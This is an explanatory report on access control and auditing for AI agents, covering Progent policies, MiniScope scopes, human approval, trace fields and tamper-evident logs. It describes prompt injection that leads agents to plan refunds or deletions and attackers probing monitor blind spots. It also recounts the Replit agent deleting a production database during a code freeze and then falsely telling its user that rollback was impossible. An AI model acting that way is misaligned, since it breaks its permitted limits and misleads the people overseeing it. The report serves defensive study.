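In a Progent rule, $E$ is either "allow" or "forbid", $t$ is the name of a tool, and each $e_i$ is a condition on the tool's arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that an address must match. The fallback $f$ determines whether Progent responds to a refusal by ending the run, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else. Progent checks calls against the rules without using a language model. It checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

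The company could write its general limit on charges like this:

```
forbid charge_card when { 1500 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
```

Progent applies general rules like this one before any rules for a particular task, and the task's rules can't override them.

The rest of the policy is much harder to write in advance. Shi and colleagues observe that a policy loose enough for every task is too broad to stop attacks, and one that fits a single task is too narrow for any other. The developer of the renewal agent could forbid it from deleting records, but can't list the right recipient for every email it will send. Zhu and colleagues add that writing correct policies takes security expertise, which many people who connect an agent to their email don't have.

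Handwritten rules can work very well when someone knows which tools to trust. Shi and colleagues wrote rules for ASB, a benchmark that includes hidden instructions in ten agent settings, and cut the attack success rate to zero. But they could study the benchmark before writing the rules, whereas a company would have to anticipate attacks it hadn't seen.

### Policies inferred from the request

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that agents will work in more contexts than anyone can encode by hand, so the policy has to depend on the context. The same email might be appropriate for one purpose and a leak for another. In their system, Conseca, a language model generates a policy for each task. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca has no deterministic check on this policy, which could be too broad if the model makes a mistake or reads a planted instruction.

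Progent also has a model write the task's policy, but limits how the model can change it later. The first version depends only on the user's request and the list of tools, which Shi and colleagues assume are trustworthy. For the renewal, it might be:

```
allow read_record when { customer == 4417 }
allow change_plan when { customer == 4417 and plan == "annual" }
allow charge_card when { customer == 4417 }
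allow send_email  when { true }
```

The last two rules are loose because the model doesn't know the price or the address yet. After the agent reads the record, the model can propose an update that replaces them:

```
allow charge_card when { customer == 4417 and amount == 1200 }
allow send_email  when { to == "ana@example.com" }
```

Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Agent-C uses to check sequences of calls, determines whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

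$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If an update allows no new calls, Progent applies it automatically. Here the solver would confirm that the old rules already allowed every charge and email that the new ones allow. If an update allows even one new call, Progent treats it as an expansion and requires approval. So if a note in the record leads the model to propose a rule that allows refunds, the agent can't make a refund until an approver agrees.

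As another precaution, Progent first has a model decide after each tool call, without seeing the result, whether an update might be necessary. A model reads the result and drafts the update only if that decision is yes.

The solver checks only that an update is narrower than the old rule, not that it is correct. If the record contained a wrong price of $1,400, the model would probably set the amount to $1,400, and the solver would accept this because the old rule allowed any amount. Progent's rules also apply to one call at a time and don't track earlier calls, so the agent could charge $1,200 twice unless an update withdrew the permission after the first charge. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within what the task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to pick one legitimate product over another.

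Shi and colleagues tested the latest version of Progent, from May 2026, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both benchmarks. With other models as the agent, the task completion rate when there were no attacks stayed the same or fell slightly.

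These results assume an approver who accepts every expansion. The AgentDojo experiments also tried other settings:

| How Progent handles updates | Attack success rate on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Narrow automatically, approve every expansion | 1.0% |
| Narrow automatically, deny every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

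Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which the model writes before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted. This works because AgentDojo's requests usually make the goal clear. When the user says "do what Alice's email asks", the first policy can only allow the agent to find that email, and the policy must be expanded before the agent can do anything else.

The 0% in the last row is less informative than it looks because the researchers assumed a user who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. They also excluded two AgentDojo attacks from all these tests because those attacks only tried to make the agent prefer a different hotel.

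Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have to approve few of them. The share of tasks needing approval would be higher, because a task can involve several updates. If each task had five updates and expansions were spread evenly, about a quarter of tasks would need a person's approval at least once.

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Progent's policies work where software can check the arguments of each call. Many services, however, offer only broad, predefined OAuth scopes. MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, chooses among these scopes without relying on a model to judge which ones give the least access the task needs.

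MiniScope reads a service's documentation to find which operations each scope allows. If everything scope $s_1$ allows is also allowed by scope $s_2$, it places $s_1$ below $s_2$ in a hierarchy. The agent submits its planned calls, and a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

$$\min \sum_v \mathrm{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{such that for every planned call } i:\ \sum_{v \text{ covers } i} x_v \ge 1$$

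Here $x_v$ is 1 if MiniScope requests scope $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope is weighted according to the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately might not give the set with the lowest total weight, because several branches of the hierarchy can cover the same call, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations.

Language models were worse at the same task, even when Zhu and colleagues gave them the planned calls and the list of scopes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The stronger models usually erred by requesting too much. They also sometimes requested too little, particularly for Outlook, where the scope names are misleading. For example, "Mail.ReadWrite" does not include "Mail.Read".

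But which scope is smallest depends on the formula used to compare scopes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope does not discuss whether its answer is unique. Suppose one scope lets the renewal agent read a customer's record and export all records, and another lets it read the record and delete it. Neither scope contains the other, and each allows two operations, so counting operations produces a tie. Someone at the company has to decide whether a leak or a deletion would be worse.

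MiniScope's permissions also can't be finer than the service's own scopes. If a scope allows sending email, MiniScope won't stop the agent from sending it to the wrong person. Zhu and colleagues could add limits on recipients, but they chose coarser permissions for personal use because they expected detailed prompts to overwhelm people.

### Agents that operate screens

All of these methods need tool calls with meaningful names and arguments. Some agents instead look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. If the renewal agent worked this way, it would charge the card by clicking a point on the billing page. A click at the same point might issue a refund on the next page, or do nothing if the page hadn't finished loading. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore consider it nonsensical to write policies in terms of clicks and keystrokes.

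Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot cover such agents yet. They suggest a future version might restrict clicks to a region of the screen, such as one application's window. That would keep the agent inside the billing program, but it could still click both the charge and refund buttons there.

However an agent clicks, its browser has to send a request to the website's server. Software can recover some of the click's meaning from that request, which may state the customer and the amount. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies policies to these requests. It needs the website's developers to explain what the requests mean, and predicting the right policy from the user's instruction is still an open problem.

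For ordinary applications, *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) derives policies by analysing the source code. It acknowledges that this could hinder adoption and that websites are harder because they are more fragmented. A company would probably do better to give its agent a proper payment tool and keep screen control for programs the agent can't operate any other way.

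### Approval as a late permission

When a person approves an action, they grant permission just before the agent acts. The advantage is that an employee who sees "charge customer 4417 $1,200" knows the customer and the amount, which no one knew when the task began. But the agent has to wait, and the employee has to read the request.

Products differ in how often they ask the user for permission. According to Zhu and colleagues, Claude asks about every call to a custom MCP tool, Codex asks only about riskier operations such as network access, and connections to services like Gmail need approval once, at the start. MiniScope asks when a plan needs a new scope. The user can refuse the scope or allow it once, for the session or always, and choosing "always" also grants it for every later task.

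The wording and grouping of permission requests also affect what the person can decide. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and text in that email leads the agent to plan a deletion as well. MiniScope then presents a single request for permission to both send and delete messages. This usefully reveals the deletion, but refusing the request also stops the reply the user wanted.

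Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them because there are so many. Zhu and colleagues expect frequent prompts to cause it, but they didn't measure it. They simulated three months of Gmail requests with different types of user, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests. The simulation gives an idea of the workload, but it can't show approval fatigue because simulated users don't get tired.

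The best evidence on real users comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, though it doesn't measure fatigue directly either. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users have to approve each action unless they change the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

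Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Experienced users, in its view, stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this, because people who had stopped paying attention would probably interrupt less. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The study can't show whether the users who kept approving each action were reading the requests.

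The agent's own questions also provide some oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Stopping to ask only helps when the model recognises that it is unsure.

The same study's sample of 998,481 customer tool calls produced the 73% figure for human involvement, as well as estimates for safeguards and irreversible actions.

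| What the context of the calls suggested | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% |
| The action was irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Claude made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. In separate checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. "Involved" is a loose term that doesn't necessarily mean someone approved the call. Some of the calls may also have been tests with no real effects.

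Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in the sample. Human involvement also fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, where mistakes are harder to spot. This is probably partly because approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The data supports this better for programming than for payments or messages. Programming made up nearly half of the calls, and people can test the result before using it.

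A company could hand the approvals to a second model, which doesn't get tired. In Sistla and colleagues' tests, a model that reviewed a coding agent's commands missed about 8% to 11% of harmful runs, depending on its instructions. Those tests used recorded runs, and nobody seems to have published measurements of how well such reviewers work in everyday use. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that even if a monitor is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for and exploit the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

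That objection is weaker when the risk is an accidental error, such as the wrong customer number, because nobody is looking for the reviewer's blind spots. Catching 90% of such errors would be valuable. For the renewal, the company could have a model compare each charge with the employee's request and pass anything doubtful to a person. Progent's fixed rule would still send every charge above $1,500 to a person, regardless of the model's assessment.

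## What a record of actions must contain

Two months after the renewal, the customer complains that she had already cancelled her subscription. The company must now find out what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who asked for it. The employee may have approved the charge, but her approval is little use as evidence if nobody recorded what she approved.

The company could have several kinds of evidence about the renewal.

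| Evidence | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A list of events that a program writes as they happen | The mail server's list of messages sent that day |
| Trace | The ordered record of one run, with its calls, arguments, results, approvals and policy decisions | The agent's four calls and the employee's approval of the charge |
| Provenance | The recorded origin of a piece of data or an instruction | The price of 1,200 dollars came from the official price list |
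| Explanation | Text that the model generates when someone asks what it did or why | "I charged the annual price because the customer is on the annual plan" |

A log often mixes events from many runs, so someone has to pick out the ones that belong to the same run. A trace is already sorted by run, but it may lack provenance. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator may have to guess whether the price came from the price list or from a note in the customer's record. The model's explanation is the weakest evidence, because it can be plausible even when it doesn't match the events.

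### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor should be able to reach after the fact:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is whether the action complied with a stated policy, $r$ is the chain of people and programs responsible, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from changes. Each part of the verdict needs its own evidence, so there are five conditions.

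| Condition | What the auditor asks | A renewal record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log has "card charged" but no amount or customer |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The record leaves out an earlier charge that the monitor blocked |
| Decidable policies | Did the action comply? | The approval has no amount to compare with the charge |
| Attributable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | The record names the sub-agent that sent the email but not the agent that started it |
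| Intact evidence | Has anyone altered the record? | Any engineer can edit the trace without leaving a sign |

They propose measures for each condition. Actions have two measures, because a log can list every action and still omit most of the details an auditor needs. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Fidelity is the share of necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the recorded actions. If an auditor needs the tool, arguments, result and time of each of the four renewal calls, and the log gives only the tool name for each call, coverage is 4/4 but fidelity is 1/4.

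A record must cover the whole run, especially when something went wrong along the way. In one example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the record contains only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent did ordinary work or rephrased a message to get around the rule. A gap in the record could also mean either that no approval took place or that nobody recorded one. Nian and colleagues suggest that marking the start and end of each phase might resolve this ambiguity, but they treat it as an open problem.

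A company has to choose its own passing score for each measure, and Nian and colleagues don't say what is good enough. They also haven't proved that the five conditions are complete, or carried out a full audit of a deployed system. They do have evidence that recording adds little delay. Aegis, a tool that some of them built, checks and records each call before it runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

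### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Checking a record against a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record doesn't contain enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write this last result as $\bot$.

Let $F_\pi$ be the fields needed to decide rule $\pi$, let $S_\pi$ be the steps in the run that could supply them, and let $\hat F(s_i;\mathcal L)$ be the fields about step $s_i$ that the record $\mathcal L$ preserves. Then

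$$F_\pi \not\subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \hat F(s_i;\mathcal L) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\mathcal L) = \bot$$

If even one necessary field is missing from every relevant step, nobody can tell from the record whether the rule was followed. This follows from the definition of $F_\pi$ as the set of fields needed to tell. Logging more events doesn't help if they all lack the same field.

An example is the rule "delete a customer record only after a person has approved the deletion of that record", and a trace with two relevant events.

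| Time | Event | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|
| 09:58 | Approval | The employee's name and the words "deletion approved" |
| 10:02 | Deletion | The agent's name and customer record 4417 |

The trace shows which record the agent deleted and that an employee gave an approval first, but not which record she approved for deletion. She may have meant 4417 or a duplicate, record 5120. The trace would be the same either way, so no analysis of it can determine which she meant, even if the company also logged ten thousand other events that day. Adding a field to the approval that identifies the record would settle the question.

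The result depends on how the company defines its fields. If the trace had a single field called "object", the deletion would fill it, and no field would count as missing. "Object deleted" and "object approved" must therefore be separate fields. The formula can also be too cautious if taken literally. If a complete trace contains no approval, the deletion clearly broke the rule, but the formula still gives "undecidable" because no step supplies the approved object.

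Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result. But it gives companies a good reason to list, before the agent starts work, the fields each rule requires, because later analysis can't recover a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

The monitor that Kekatos and colleagues used had no "undecidable" outcome. It let the attack in chain 395 pass, although the record didn't show what the approval covered. A monitor with a third outcome could have sent the case to a person.

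### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that a trace should contain for each event. For the charge in the renewal, they might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | 10:03:12 |
| Actor | Renewal agent |
| Tool | Payment tool |
| Action | Charge card |
| Object | Subscription of customer 4417 |
| Recipient | The company's bank account |
| Source | Official price list |
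| Approval identifier | The employee's approval at 10:01 |
| Session identifier | This renewal run |
| State before | Annual plan unpaid |
| State after | Annual plan paid |
| Trust domain | The company's own systems |

Kekatos and colleagues say that all of this information is available when the agent calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. That seems optimistic for the state after the action, which the software may be unable to determine if the connection drops.

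A company would probably need a few more fields. The list has no separate field for the amount, so an auditor couldn't check that an approval of 1,200 dollars matched the charge. It has only one actor per event, which isn't enough to follow a chain of agents. It also has no field for whether an action is reversible, although Kekatos and colleagues looked for that information when they examined existing benchmarks.

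The benchmarks contain little of this information. The table gives the share of runs or records in which each item was available.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
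| State before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action is reversible | None | None | None |

All three benchmarks also lack session identifiers and trust domains. Because of these gaps, researchers can't use the benchmarks to test many rules about approvals, time or state. Companies' own records may be more complete, since the benchmarks were designed to measure attacks and agent behaviour.

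A column for approvals would be useful only if the user had a chance to approve something. In STAC, users send an average of 2.6 messages per run, so approvals are possible. Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for words that granted permission and found some in 39 of the 483 attacks. An approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483.

Inferring approvals from the wording of a trace is also unreliable. An early version of Kekatos and colleagues' software treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it matched the names of unrelated Slack tools. An explicit approval field would have avoided that mistake.

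Even a trace with the right fields can give false assurance if an attacker can influence their contents. Kekatos and colleagues tried simple and stricter payee rules on AgentDojo, and the results differed only under attack. A company that tests its records only on normal runs would therefore miss this weakness.

### Following responsibility through a run

If the renewal email reaches the wrong person, the company has to trace it back from the mail service. Nian and colleagues write the chain of responsibility starting from whatever carried out the action:

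$$\rho = (\text{mail service},\ \text{mail tool},\ \text{sub-agent},\ \text{renewal agent},\ \text{employee})$$

Investigators can follow this chain only if the mail service records which tool contacted it, the tool records which agent called it, and so on back to the employee's request. If the sub-agent's record doesn't identify the agent that started it, investigators can recover only the first three links. Nian and colleagues count such an action as incompletely attributed, even though the record identifies the program that wrote the email. Their own tool, Aegis, has this gap because it records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain of delegation.

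Some influences on an action lie outside the chain of delegations. In the earlier example with three agents, a support agent's mistaken note led to a $4,800 charge. The support agent delegated nothing, so tracing the charge back through the delegations would not lead to that agent. Investigators would need to know who wrote the note and which agents read it. For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a graph that has an arrow wherever one component's output influenced another's action.

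An auditor can sometimes tell which agent wrote which parts of a multi-agent run's output, even without logs. Implicit execution tracing slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can look for each agent's pattern in the final text. Nian and colleagues report that in runs with four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

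In a harder test, the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. Attribution accuracy was then only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this is weak evidence unless the measure requires more than naming the right agent. It may require more, since the other methods scored far below chance.

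These figures measure who wrote the text, not who caused a failure. If the renewal agent gives its sub-agent a wrong address, the sub-agent writes and sends the email but isn't the source of the error. When several agents are involved, tracing who caused an outcome is a largely unsolved problem, according to Nian and colleagues. With a full trace, investigators can at least test a suspected cause by rerunning the agent with one input changed.

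### Framework, operating system and service

The agent framework, the software that runs the loop, usually produces the trace. The operating system and the services the agent contacts can keep their own records.

| Who makes the record | What it can contain | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The request, tool calls, arguments, returned results, approvals and blocked calls | Whether a side effect took place, and what a script did after the agent started it |
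| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | The purpose of an action, and the contents of encrypted messages |
| Receiving service | The completed charge, its time and the credential used | The employee's instruction, and calls that a monitor blocked before they arrived |

After a dropped connection and a retry, the framework may record one error and one successful charge, while the payment service records two charges. Only the framework's record shows that the second charge was a retry. A charge at the payment service without a matching tool call may mean that the agent has another way to charge the customer's card.

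A record made at the operating system level helps most with coding agents. Tether, for example, infers copies and uploads from system calls. A framework that recorded only the text of a command could miss them. This kind of record is less useful for the renewal agent, since it may show only an encrypted connection to the payment service.

Services often can't tell whether an agent contacted them, or which one. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that the receiving service can verify where they came from, and Cloudflare supports a similar method. The signature shows which agent sent the request, but doesn't by itself identify the person who instructed it.

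To combine the records, investigators need an identifier that appears in all of them. The renewal agent's framework could send its session identifier with the charge, and the payment service could store it. Combining records is harder when they belong to different companies that don't want to share everything. Nian and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database while software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an agent. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. After the deletion, he asked the agent what had happened.

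| What the agent told Lemkin | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this |
| Rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone | Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked |
| It had run commands without permission | Lemkin described the freeze, but checking each command would require a trace with any approvals |
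| It had panicked when its queries came back empty | A trace could confirm the empty results, but not the panic |

Although the agent was right about the deletion, it was wrong that the data couldn't be recovered. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces posts in which Lemkin wrote that the agent had assured him that Replit's rollback feature didn't cover databases. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account.

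The agent's confession attracted a lot of attention. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* quotes the agent's admission of "a catastrophic error in judgment". But the same model also made the false claim about rollback, and an apology doesn't make the rest of an account more reliable. Even the reported number of lost records, more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, seems to have come from the agent.

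The public accounts of the recovery also differ. Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, and an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. These may all describe the same event, since Lemkin could have started Replit's rollback by hand. The database service's own log could show who started the recovery and which copy it used.

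Recovery can also erase part of the record. According to a description quoted by The Stack, Replit's rollback reverts the AI's conversation context, among other things, so a user who rolls back a damaged project might lose part of the conversation that led to the damage. It would be safer to keep the record where neither the agent nor the rollback can change it.

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production databases, improve its rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These measures make a similar deletion less likely or easier to repair, but none would give a user in Lemkin's position a better record of what the agent did.

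### What law and international guidance ask for

The EU AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The renewal agent probably wouldn't qualify, but an agent that screens job applicants probably would. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and oversee its operation.

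Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention tool calls, arguments or approvals, so a log could probably satisfy its wording and still lack the information needed to check many rules.

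Providers, who develop these systems or put them on the market, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both articles allow exceptions in other laws, particularly data-protection law. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

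None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| High-risk systems | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed uses, such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
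| Systems that are part of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even for older systems |

Technical standards could eventually specify what a good log contains. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

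The Singapore Consensus is voluntary but more specific about agents. Bengio and colleagues ask agent developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, and to let users inspect what an agent did for them. Developers should also make agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the records consistent.

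Bengio and colleagues also want developers to log the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A developer can record the text the agent retrieved and the reasoning it wrote, but neither establishes what influenced a choice.

Regulators have been described as converging on records that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This seems to overstate the EU AI Act, since Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper evidence.

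### Full traces and privacy

A full trace of the renewal contains the customer's name, email address, plan and any notes that staff have written about her. It is in effect a second copy of her record, and it may remain after the company deletes the original. It is also a target for attackers. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately because they can contain sensitive inputs and tool arguments.

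Nian and colleagues acknowledge that comprehensive records can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. They suggest recording selectively, redacting sensitive details, restricting access, or storing cryptographic commitments, which can be used later to confirm what a record contained without revealing it beforehand. They haven't shown which of these methods keeps enough detail for an audit.

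Their result on missing fields helps to show how redaction can make records harder to check. If the company deletes the customer number from both the approval and the charge, nobody can check that the employee approved a charge to that customer. The company could instead replace each customer number with a code calculated using a secret key. The same number always produces the same code, so an auditor can check that the approval and the charge are for the same customer without learning who the customer is. If the calculation didn't use a secret key, anybody could find the number behind a code by calculating the code for every possible number, because customer numbers are short.

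Codes like these work only for rules that check whether two values match. Checking a 1,500-dollar limit requires the actual amount, and checking a rule against promising discounts requires the text of the email. The company could keep amounts, times and coded identifiers for several years but delete the full text much sooner, as long as it respected any legal minimum. If a customer disputed a charge after the text was deleted, the company could still show how much it had charged and whether an employee had approved it, but it couldn't check what the agent's email had promised.

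## Whether the record can be trusted

Suppose the company answers the customer's complaint with a trace that shows one charge of 1,200 dollars and the employee's approval a minute or two earlier. The company wrote and stored the trace, and could have edited it before showing it to anyone. Four things have to be true before the customer's bank can rely on the trace.

| Property | In the renewal | What can establish it |
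|---|---|---|
| No entry was altered | Nobody changed 1,400 dollars to 1,200 | Cryptography, if an outsider holds a fingerprint of the log |
| No entry was removed | Nobody deleted the entry for a second charge | Cryptography, if the outsider's fingerprint covers that entry |
| Every action was entered | No charge took place outside the log | Control over every route to the payment service, and comparison with other records |
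| Each entry was true when made | The card really was charged 1,200 dollars | Comparison with other records |

A tamper-evident log deals only with the first two.

### A four-entry hash chain

In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same hash, or fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value, then

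$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The table shows the renewal as a hash chain. The hashes are invented and have only four characters, while real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Content | Original hash | Hash after an edit to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the record of customer 4417 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Change the plan to annual (edited to "monthly") | a90d | 5d47 |
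| 3 | Charge 1,200 dollars | 33f8 | c81a |
| 4 | Send the email | e2b6 | 09fe |

Say an engineer changes "annual" to "monthly" in the second entry. If she leaves the stored hashes alone, anyone who recomputes them gets 5d47 where the log has a90d. If she replaces a90d with 5d47, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it depends on a90d. To hide the edit, she has to recompute every hash from the second entry on.

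She can do that almost instantly, since nothing in the formula is secret. The new chain is consistent and ends in 09fe, so only someone who kept the original last hash, e2b6, can tell that it has changed. A hash chain therefore lets us protect a whole log by protecting one short code, which has to be stored where the engineer can't change it.

Removing entries from the end is even easier, because the first three entries form a valid chain on their own. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of a signed log. The checks caught edited entries and forged signatures, but they missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

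Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry. This 90% detection rate isn't the chance of catching a random edit, because they chose the last two positions deliberately. They also created ten forks, each a second history that branches off from the same beginning. The chain exposed none, because each version was internally consistent.

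### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, the bank also needs every later entry, and many of those will concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, is left. For the renewal:

$$a_i = H(e_i), \qquad b_{12} = H(a_1 \| a_2), \qquad b_{34} = H(a_3 \| a_4), \qquad \mathrm{root} = H(b_{12} \| b_{34})$$

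The company uses an inclusion proof to prove to the bank that the charge is in the log. It sends entry 3 and two hashes, $a_4$ and $b_{12}$, to the bank. The bank computes $a_3$, then $b_{34}$, then the root, and compares it with the root it already holds.

Each added level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for a log of 10,000 entries.

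A consistency proof is similarly short and shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. An auditor who saved last month's root can use the proof to check that nobody has since altered or removed any entries covered by that root.

### Signatures, receipts and witnesses

The logger can also sign each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This takes very little time. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) measured about 0.02 milliseconds to sign a short message and 0.07 milliseconds to verify it. The engineer who wants to edit the log then also needs the private key, but whoever holds that key can still sign a different version later.

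A signed receipt makes it riskier to remove an entry from the log. If the logger gives the bank a receipt for the entry at the time of a charge, and the company later produces a log without that entry, the bank can prove that something is wrong. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) points to Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Its logs issue signed promises to include a certificate within a set time, and auditors can later find any broken promise.

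The company could still show one version of the log to the bank and another to an auditor, with valid signatures on both. The bank and the auditor would discover this only if they or an outside witness compared the roots of the two versions.

Another option is to publish each root where anyone can read it and nobody can change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder groups events into batches and puts one 32-byte root per batch on a public blockchain. When the roots were published, their checks exposed all ten forks. They estimate that publishing a root for every 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At four events per renewal, $2.30 would cover 25,000 renewals, although network fees vary a lot.

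Entries made since the last publication remain exposed to tampering. At one event per second, publishing in batches of 100 leaves entries exposed for up to 100 seconds. Publishing in batches of ten cuts this to ten seconds, at ten times the cost.

A blockchain is most useful when the parties have never agreed on anyone they both trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for a company and its bank, which can agree on one in advance.

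### Who holds the keys

Zhang's PunkGo, the Flight Recorder and Aegis all keep tamper-evident records of agents' actions, but each depends on a different party's honesty.

| | PunkGo | Flight Recorder | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the log and its keys | The owner of the computer | The company that runs the agent | Presumably the company that runs the agent |
| What that party could do | Rebuild the whole tree with different entries | Leave out events, delay publication or withhold the contents | Rewrite the chain and sign it again |
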